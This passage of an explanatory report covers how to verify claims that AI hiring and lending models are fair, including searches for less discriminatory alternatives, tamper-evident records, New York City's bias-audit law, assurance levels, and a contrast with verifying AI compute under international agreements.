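Both alternatives improved the impact ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Relman Colfax judged that Model 2 would probably have been a viable replacement and that Model 4 lost too much accuracy. The profit figures are based on the false assumption that Upstart's own model predicts perfectly, so they may overstate the cost.

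In a separate experiment with simplified models, an alternative model's error was 8.9 points higher than its baseline's on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the following quarter. This suggests that small losses of accuracy in development may not last, but the evidence is fairly weak because the monitor had used some of the later loans to choose which variables to remove.

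Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor never recommended Model 2 and instead recommended that Upstart use the same method for future versions. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart adopted most of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and a test before every update, but rejected the rule about accuracy, a disagreement the two sides never resolved.

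Upstart preferred to test both models on the same borrowers and look at the difference. This is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases, but it can also detect differences too small to matter to the business. The monitor's range is also a poor guide to which differences matter, because it depends on the amount of testing. The monitor estimated that with the 15 subsets Upstart normally uses, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would barely fall within it. A limit based on what lost accuracy costs the business, agreed before the search, would avoid this problem.

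The monitor was right that if a company accepts no loss of accuracy, it can run an elaborate search for alternative models every year and never change anything. Developers build the original model to score as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so alternatives usually score slightly worse on it.

The public reports also leave out the exact impact ratios, because Upstart considered them commercially sensitive. Outsiders can see that an alternative existed and roughly how much accuracy it would have lost, but not how much fairer it was.

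### Whether any search is enough

A search cannot prove that no better model exists, because the next one tried might be better than all the others. Companies have a related practical complaint that nobody has told them when they may stop searching.

For simple models, a computer can sometimes determine whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. According to Laufer and colleagues, a method published in 2024 by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun finds such alternatives among linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, while limiting both kinds of error on a fixed dataset. In general, however, Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any alternative exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also prove that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close as it liked to the best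 alternative. Real companies have only samples, so the result doesn't guarantee that they can do the same. It does show why the claim should include δ, since a vendor can't rule out every tiny improvement and doesn't need to.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. The vendor fixes a random training procedure, the cost c of training one more model, and the value b of reducing the gap by one unit. It may stop when

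expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c ÷ b

If a run costs $50 and the vendor values a reduction of 0.01 at $5,000, then b is $500,000 and the search can stop once another run would narrow the gap by 0.0001 or less on average. The vendor can't know this average exactly, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability even though the vendor checks repeatedly during the search.

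The benefit of training more models falls quickly because each new one has to beat all the earlier ones. After 60 random runs, the next has only a 1 in 61 chance of producing the lowest measured gap so far. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that gains had dropped to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and much sooner in several cases.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a search could go on forever, but only for the procedure the vendor fixed. We learn nothing about a model that predicts how long people stay from a thousand runs that all predict managers' ratings. The vendor also chooses b, and a vendor that places little value on fairness can stop searching almost at once, so an outsider should check b first.

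Outsiders can also look for a better alternative, and finding one would refute the claim. The search is hard without the vendor's data and code, and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that investigators still lack efficient methods for it. Outsiders can also cheat, because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, anyone who already has the data can write a rule with perfect accuracy on one set of people and no gap on another by treating each person as a special case. A proposed alternative therefore has to work well on new applicants, or at least be no more complicated than the model it would replace.

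### Records that a vendor can't write afterwards

Much of the evidence for a design claim consists of documents, and a vendor facing a lawsuit has every reason to improve them.

| Record | What it can support | How a vendor could produce it later |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Who is in the data, and who is missing | Write it from memory, leaving out known problems |
| Labelling instructions | What "suitable" meant to the people who judged past applicants | Rewrite the instructions, though labellers may have kept copies |
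| Before-and-after tests | That a particular step narrowed the gap | Rerun old versions and keep only the good results |
| Rejected versions | That the chosen model was the best available | Train bad models now and call them old candidates |
| Log of decisions | What the vendor knew, and when | Write or edit entries and change their dates |

Records of the early stages matter because a test of the final model can't show where a problem began. Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of image standardisation, a routine step that can suppress features important for some groups.

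Commitments can prevent backdating. Each time the vendor adds an entry to its log, it calculates

new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

and sends the result to an outside timestamping service or a public transparency log. If the vendor later alters an entry from March, every hash from March onwards changes and no longer matches the copies that outsiders hold. The log can include the hashes of datasets, labelling instructions and rejected models, so the vendor can't invent a rejected model a year later.

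A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date, but the record may have been false from the start. A vendor could also have deliberately trained weak alternatives to make its preferred model look good. An auditor can check for this by retraining some of those alternatives with sensible settings. Omissions are harder to find. Consecutive run numbers and bills for computing time can reveal large unrecorded searches, but a small screening model may train in minutes on a laptop, leaving little such evidence.

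Punishing vendors for what their logs contain would make them more likely to leave things out. Laufer and colleagues found that even vendors who search honestly often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap. A fair reader would judge a vendor's decision on the figures it had at the time.

Before-and-after tests need to be repeated as well as dated. Suppose the vendor reweights its training data and the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.07. If the gap varies randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.015, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so a fall of 0.03 could easily be luck. With ten runs before the change and ten after, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is only about 0.007, and the same fall is strong evidence that the reweighting worked. Vendors often make several changes at once,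 so the clearest test removes one change at a time from the finished system.

### Proof of training data

A dataset's hash shows that the vendor had the data, but not that it trained the model on them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a remedy, proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives a verifier the data in the order they were used for training, the training code, and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier repeats parts of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. Because models temporarily memorise recent data, the verifier can also check whether a saved copy does unusually well on the examples it was supposedly just trained on.

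The developer must also commit to its random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it can't try many seeds and pick one that produces a convenient result. But a search for less discriminatory models deliberately tries many seeds. The developer can meet the requirement and still run this search if it commits to a list of seeds in advance and reports the model that each one produced.

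If training has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 at random, the check would miss undeclared data in a single stretch 98% of the time. It also requires vendors to show the verifier everything, which many would refuse to do.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training remove the need to show the data, but they are extremely slow. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving every training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, would take 118,671 hours, more than 13 years. The paper's alternative takes about 89 minutes, but it proves the value of a measure that predicts how well a model will perform on new data, which isn't a measure of bias. Like earlier proofs of training, it also assumes that the dataset is authentic. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data and proof of learning among the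 field's open problems.

Even a perfect proof that the model came from these records would support only part of a design claim, because it would not show that the records were fair.

### An assurance case for the CV screener

An assurance case combines these pieces and states the assumptions behind each. Suppose the vendor replaces screener A with screener C and claims, "When we released C on 1 June, no alternative available to us both came within two points of our most accurate candidate screener's accuracy and had a gap between male and female applicants to this employer that was at least 0.03 smaller than C's. Our design steps helped narrow the gap."

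| The claim needs | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures for accuracy and gap | Independent test of all four candidates on 10,000 new applications | The records of who did well are fair to both groups |
| A wide enough search | Committed plan, log of every run, stopping calculation | The vendor hid no better candidate |
| Reasonable limits | Dated estimate of what wrong decisions cost the employer | Nobody inflated the cost to exclude fairer models |
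| Steps that worked | Ten runs with and ten without each step | The comparison runs were not deliberately weak |
| The right system in use | Attestation of the model, prompt and threshold | The employer applies the threshold that the vendor tested |

The claim fails if any of the five assumptions in the table is wrong. If each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all five would hold only about 77% of the time. The assumption in the second row is probably the weakest, and more testing would not strengthen it. A sceptical reader can therefore start with the last column and ask what the vendor did to check each assumption.

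The vendor usually writes the form, and a neat table can make a thin search look thorough. Someone with an interest in finding faults should therefore review it, with access to the underlying log.

### What European law and current standards ask for

The EU AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to manage training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. This covers the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and what the data are supposed to measure. Providers must look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If nothing else would work, providers may use sensitive data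 such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

The Act also requires technical documentation, including the main design choices, the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This is much of the evidence needed to support a design claim. But a signature, unlike a commitment, doesn't prevent backdating. Article 10 also doesn't set a maximum gap or explicitly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. Providers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, although authorities can ask for the documents.

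The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. A vendor that advertises compliance should therefore say whether the duties already apply to it or it is following them early.

One of the late standards, prEN 18283, covers managing bias. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting it when the Commission made its proposal. Two international documents are already available. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict numbers. Developers who follow IEEE 7003-2024 keep a "bias profile", a running record of whom the system affects, how well the data represent them, and what the developer decided about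 the risks. Neither document sets a universal limit on the gap, so a vendor could follow both and still sell screener A when it could have sold screener C.

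## Independent audits and records of real decisions

An employer that uses a CV screener builds up records of every applicant the screener scores, whereas a laboratory test depends on a sample that somebody chose. These records can also show what recruiters did with the scores and whether the gap between groups has changed since the last test, although a small employer will be slow to notice a change because it has few applicants each month.

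Researchers seldom see such records. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a team from three American universities obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, which screened about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. A model trained on how the employer's current staff played then either recommended each applicant or did not.

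Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions failed, and those positions received 15% of applications.

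Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Sarah Bana, on how this happens. A model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Pooling can therefore hide a gap as well as create the kind seen with the engineering and clerical applicants.

The vendor had also tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Only the decision records showed that, despite this constraint, not every position met the four-fifths rule once real people applied.

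### What the records leave out

Many records don't include the applicant's group. In the pymetrics data, 62% of applicants had not reported belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. The researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had stated their race, and they expect their figures to understate the problem.

Missing labels can hide a gap in pass rates between groups or create a false one. Suppose everyone in the CV screener's first group states their group, but some people in the second don't. Those in the second group who pass might answer more often than those who fail because the employer asks again at interview, which would raise the group's measured pass rate. They might also answer less often because they fear discrimination later, which would lower it.

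| Screener | True pass rates | Second-group passes with a label | Second-group rejections with a label | Measured pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 50% and 40% | 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 3,000 | 50% and 50% |
| Fair | 50% and 50% | 1,500 of 2,500 | 2,250 of 2,500 | 50% and 40% |

An auditor who sees only the labelled applicants would clear the biased screener and accuse the fair one.

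Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how wrong a published figure could be. They assume that all x unlabelled people belong to one group, which gives

passed ÷ (applied + x) ≤ group's pass rate ≤ (passed + x) ÷ (applied + x)

For the biased screener, x is 200 + 1,200 = 1,400. The second group's pass rate could be anywhere from 1,800/5,000 = 36% to 3,200/5,000 = 64%. If the first group's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.72 and 1.28, so the auditor can't tell whether the screener meets the four-fifths rule.

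The vendor may not know which groups the unlabelled applicants belong to, but it does know whether the screener passed them. Only 200 of the 1,400 passed (14%), compared with 50% of the other applicants. Such a large difference suggests that the unlabelled applicants are unlike the rest, so an audit should always report their pass rate.

Records also can't show how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so equalised odds can't be calculated exactly. An employer could learn something by interviewing a small random sample of them, without telling the recruiters which ones they are. For the CV screener, interviewing 2% of the 5,500 rejected applicants would add 110 interviews. That is too few to compare the two groups reliably, but the employer could combine the results from several rounds of hiring.

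An employer's overall figures mix the screener's decisions with those of its recruiters. Suppose each group has 5,000 applicants, and recruiters interview 1,000 of the 2,500 who passed in the first group and 1,000 of the 2,000 who passed in the second. Both groups then have a 20% chance of an interview, so the employer's figures don't show the screener's gap of 0.10. Biased recruiters could also make a fair screener look biased. To separate the two effects, an auditor needs a log of each score, the threshold, the recommendation and the recruiter's decision. The pymetrics records end with the recommendation, and the company's clients used recommendations in different ways. Some saw red, yellow and green ratings instead of a yes or no.

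### New York City's mandatory audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software, Local Law 144. Mayuga (2025), who then headed the agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may use an automated hiring tool only if they have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tool.

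The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The ratio can be very different at the threshold the employer uses. In the earlier table of thresholds, the CV screener's impact ratio would be about 0.84 at the median score, but it is 0.50 at a threshold of 0.80.

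The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. It also leaves many choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules don't settle how an auditor should get access to the system, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out some periods of historical data if they disclose the omission.

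Employers have the most discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same screener, and only one would need an audit because it gives the screener's output more weight than any other criterion.

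*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. With some help from the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not call the other employers non-compliant, because an employer without a report might not use an automated hiring tool or might have decided that the law didn't cover it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

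Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but other researchers had already archived it. The employer's reason is not publicly known, but it may have stopped using the tool.

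Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This could be consistent with the earlier count of nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each of 30 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of audits would include at least one.

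The data behind the ratios were often poor:

- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. By the formula above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would still be 28%.
- Auditors may pool data from many employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. In 62% of the audits, readers could not tell which jobs the tool was for.
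- In 16% of the reports, the auditor used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results may have had nothing to do with the tool.

Enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of July 2023 to June 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the right agency.

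Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had received no complaints under the law. This is weak evidence about the tools, because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them and a complaint by telephone might have been misdirected. The agency promised the Comptroller that it would make improvements, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner with a particular interest in algorithmic decisions.

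A published audit under this law shows that an auditor calculated certain ratios from a certain dataset. A low ratio for a large group is a good reason to investigate. But high ratios don't show that the employer's own applicants fared equally well, or that the employer uses the threshold the auditor assumed. They also don't show that the tool treats older or disabled applicants fairly, because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Readers can learn almost nothing from the absence of an audit.

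### When an auditor's word is evidence

A lenient auditor makes a pass weaker evidence, just as a cheating vendor does. If an auditor who needs repeat business passes half of the biased tools it examines, its pass can at most double the odds that a claim is true. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor whose reports said whether a tool had "passed" various standards, and they found no published report of a failure. Readers can't tell whether the auditor was too lenient or its clients kept failures to themselves.

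Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. This matters because an employer can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes the findings. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. A regulator could go further by charging all vendors a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

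An honest auditor can still mislead if the client chooses the test. In the three examinations of pymetrics, the company's own researchers reported only the reassuring pooled ratios, the outside researchers it funded looked at how it had trained its models, and only the university team examined each position. These studies differed in more than their independence, so they don't prove that funding changed the findings. But they show that three accurate studies of one vendor can leave very different impressions, which is why auditors need to be free to choose their own tests.

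Auditors also need enough access to run those tests. A vendor that supplies only a table of pass rates, for example, has already decided how to group the applicants. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and the auditors they hire usually can't inspect the vendor's system or training data.

Finally, an auditor needs the right to publish unfavorable findings. The university team had to protect pymetrics' confidential business information, but the company could not edit, restrict or veto the research. Under Local Law 144, the employer posts the report, so it can also withhold it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. This would also preserve old audits, some of which were lost when new versions replaced them at the same web address.

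### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in time, access, cost and how much the auditor takes on trust. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; queries to the system and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
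| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million a year |

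Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 perhaps by early 2027 and level 4 perhaps by late 2027, if investment began soon. At level 3 and above, the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

The levels were designed for safety and security at leading AI companies, but the basic idea applies equally well to bias, because an auditor who relies on a vendor's statements can be misled about a pass rate as easily as about a dangerous capability. Several level 2 methods also apply directly to the testing and identity claims. Auditors at that level repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for selective reporting and check that the model they examined is the one in use.

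The lists of what to inspect need more adaptation. A safety auditor can often find a dangerous capability in the developer's laboratory, but a bias auditor has to estimate an average over real applicants, and employers hold most of the records and group labels. Even unlimited access to the vendor may therefore not be enough. The higher levels also require access to the model's weights, which adds little when measuring the gap. The costs reflect the size of the companies involved, so a CV screener should be much cheaper to audit.

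By this standard, a Local Law 144 audit based only on the vendor's figures would fall short of level 1, since the auditor may never query the tool. A bias audit equivalent to level 2 would include the vendor's complete test history, a check of which model is in use, and decision logs from several employers the auditor picks. Level 2 is a reasonable minimum for a widely used hiring tool.

### Evidence a vendor would not volunteer

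Some unfavourable evidence comes from people outside the control of the vendor and its auditor. A *bias bounty* pays outsiders to find harms. In 2021 Twitter ran one on the algorithm it had used to crop photographs, and the winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Such a finding can refute a broad claim of fairness, but it doesn't show how many people the problem affects. A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence of low bias unless many capable people tried and had good access to the system.

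Employees may know things that no outsider could find, such as a test the vendor ran and never reported. Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and lawsuits, and their silence is evidence of the vendor's honesty only if they would have reported wrongdoing. Suppose that when a vendor hides bad results, an employee comes forward one time in five. Silence then multiplies the odds that the vendor is honest by only 1/0.8 = 1.25. If protection and rewards raised the chance to four in five, silence would multiply the odds by 1/0.2 = 5. Level 4 of the assurance scheme includes rewards for employees who disclose theft or unreported computing. For bias, rewards should go to employees who disclose unreported tests or falsified logs.

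Courts can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, a large provider of hiring software, after he had been turned down for more than 100 positions. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because its software does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. In June 2026 the judge was still considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law. These rulings concern who can be sued and do not address how the software treats each group, so the case shows how slowly evidence can emerge through lawsuits.

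Plaintiffs also need a law that makes unjustified disparities unlawful. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of federal job discrimination law that covers practices with unequal effects, whatever the employer intended.

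Fear of lawsuits can also lead employers to withhold evidence. *Null Compliance* calculates that an employer that ignores Local Law 144 risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad audit may therefore find it cheaper to break the publication rule than to give plaintiffs the figures. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish.

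## How this differs from verifying computing power or facilities

Researchers who write about verifying AI are often concerned with computing power, or *compute*, rather than with how a system treats people. They want to know how many AI chips a company or country has, where the chips are and what they are used for. Most of this work is meant for international agreements that would limit the most powerful AI systems. Rival countries might break such agreements if nobody could check compliance. Verifying compute uses some of the same tools as a bias audit, including commitments and attestation, but the two are separate projects.

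### What compute verification checks

An agreement might limit how many chips a country runs outside inspected sites, or how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one model. The EU AI Act already puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on figures developers report about themselves. Other proposals would ban training but allow *inference*, which means running a finished model. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes such a ban as arguably easier to check than a limit on the size of training runs.

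Inspectors could start with chip records, because so few companies make the essential parts. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could register each new AI chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data centre.

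Chips already in use are harder to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and located those holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to their owners.

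Inside a known data centre, inspectors can measure power and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements like these, but only in cloud services whose customers weren't trying to hide their training. A power meter alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation. Attestation gives more detail because it identifies the code that ran.

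Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check a developer's account of a training run:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a hash of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register, read the saved hashes and ask for a transcript that accounts for each one.
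4. They re-run parts of the transcript to check it, as in proof of training data.

A hash with no matching transcript reveals an undeclared run. If a run used 1% of the registered chips and each of those chips saved a hash, inspecting 300 registered chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

### Why compute suits inspection

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief, gives five technical reasons to start verification with compute. Advanced AI requires it. Large clusters of chips are detectable because of their size and power use. Compute is *excludable*, meaning suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a copy of data or code can copy it again. Engineers can count chips and operations. Production is concentrated, with one company making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

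Bias has few of these properties. Satellite images can't distinguish a biased screening tool from a fair one, and no supplier can withhold bias. An auditor can quantify it, but only after someone has chosen a measure. There is also no single factory to inspect. For example, the vendor pymetrics built models around the staff of many different employers.

The board adds that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. But it thinks it is or will soon be possible to check whether a developer followed an agreed evaluation procedure. Such a check would support part of a testing claim, though it wouldn't show that the procedure was any good.

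Compute is still not easy to verify. The board reports that experts disagree about whether hardware could support verification between rival states. The most optimistic estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in limits on their use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. By contrast, an auditor with a good sample of the CV screener's decisions can measure its gap now.

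### An inspector and an auditor

Suppose the CV screener is a language model with 8 billion parameters. It performs about 16 billion operations per token, so reading 10,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.6 × 10^17 operations. One H100 could do that in roughly seven minutes.

Suppose an inspector knows exactly where a chip is, how much electricity it used and how many operations it performed. The vendor might be using it to run a CV screener that passes 50% of men and 40% of women, or a retrained version that passes 45% of each. Both have the same number of parameters, so they need the same number of operations to read the same CVs. The inspector's measurements are equally likely in either case, so they don't change the odds that the screener is fair.

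An inspector with a recording of every number that passed through the chip could work out which applicants passed, but would still need to know which applicants were women, and some CVs don't include that. To check equalised odds, the inspector would also need to know which applicants would have done the job well. This information isn't in the data centre, and somebody would still have to choose the measure and the limit.

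An auditor who has a complete log of the screener's decisions, accurate group labels and an agreed measure of bias can calculate the gap between groups without knowing where the chip is. Location matters only indirectly, when the auditor relies on attestation to show which model made the decisions. Some attacks on trusted hardware require physical access, so it then helps to know who can reach the machine.

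### Comparing the two tasks

| | Chips and data centres | Bias in the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker measures | Physical quantities, such as chips and electricity | A difference between groups, on a measure somebody chose |
| Typical claim | No undeclared site or training run exists | One named system has a gap below a limit |
| Role of the population | None, as the count is the same whoever uses the chips | Large, as the gap can change when different people apply |
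| Speed of change | Slow for buildings, fast for what runs in them | Seconds, if an employer moves the threshold |
| Main secrets | Locations, military uses, model weights, training methods | Applicants' personal data, the model, the test cases |
| Visible without the other side's help | Large sites and most owners of chips, but not the details of the work | Decisions, if employers share them, but not how the model reached them |
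| Cost of missing a violation | A rival may gain a lead that nobody can reverse | People lose job opportunities unfairly |
| Cost of a false alarm | A dispute between states, or the end of an agreement | A fair product loses customers |

The contrast in the first row isn't absolute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how much of their compute goes into making models more capable, which requires someone to decide which research counts as doing that. But people who disagree about that can still agree on the number of chips.

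The difference in the second row has the largest practical effect. A country that promises not to train a very large model is claiming that no such training run is happening anywhere on its territory, so inspectors have to look for undeclared data centres, which may send nothing to anyone who would report them. A vendor's result claim concerns a system that employers already use. If the vendor secretly sent some applications to another model, those answers would arrive without a valid attestation, and the employer could notice.

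Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make a related point. They divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that a developer's account of how it used its chips is accurate;
- checking that the declared models, data and code have the required properties;
- checking that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work;
- checking that there are no hidden data centres or other large collections of chips.

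An agreement about everything a country does needs all four tasks, but Baker and colleagues say a verifier can skip or simplify some of them for a narrower claim, such as a positive statement about how a developer used its chips. The first task resembles checking an identity claim, and the second resembles checking a result claim. A buyer of the CV screener who has evidence for both claims can ignore the other two tasks.

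A testing claim is less simple, because the vendor is also claiming that it reported every test it ran. Like a promise not to train a large model, this is a claim that something doesn't exist. An inspector could in principle search the vendor's computing records for unreported tests, but in practice the tests are far too small to find. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months do about 26 million times as much computation as the seven-minute test of 10,000 CVs.

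More accurate accounting wouldn't remove that difference. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit the error in a company's compute disclosures to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips, enough to repeat the test of the screener more than a million times a day. A public register of tests works better for this purpose because nobody has to search for unregistered tests.

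Changing the model can take just as little computing power. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so one chip could retrain the screener on 10,000 CVs in about 20 minutes. That is about one 20-millionth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, but the retraining could double the gap or remove it. Comparing hashes of the model from before and after would reveal the change immediately.

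Outsiders can also observe different things in the two cases. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can observe the general pattern of each other's investments in chips and power without cooperation, but can't reliably learn the details of what the chips compute. An employer using the CV screener, by contrast, sees every recommendation it receives and can compare pass rates without asking the vendor, but may not know which company's data centre the screener runs in.

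The consequences of a wrong result affect how much evidence each task needs. Countries may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they are confident of catching a rival that cheats. They also need to avoid false accusations. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements wrongly suggest AI training. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous signs by first asking for clarification, then inspecting more closely, before imposing any penalty.

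If an auditor wrongly clears the CV screener, 500 fewer people from the second group will pass in each round of 5,000 than if they passed at the first group's rate. That is a serious harm, but the auditor can test again with the next round of applicants and correct the mistake for later applicants. A 5% chance of error may therefore be acceptable in a hiring audit repeated every few months, even if it would be too high for a treaty that countries rely on for their security.

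### Where the two tasks meet

Verifying compute and verifying low bias both require knowing which model a chip is running. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims the firm's technology might check, including that certain chips are running a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. If those evaluations include a bias test, the claim covers both the model's identity and its test results. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The article also describes a test site at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. Knowing about those failures would help bias auditors who rely on attestation.

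The Advisory Board also suggests using trusted hardware to run private tests on private models. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The board warns that the hardware probably wouldn't stop every attack by a state. A vendor of hiring software is a much weaker opponent than a state, so hardware that isn't secure enough to verify a treaty might still be secure enough for a bias audit.

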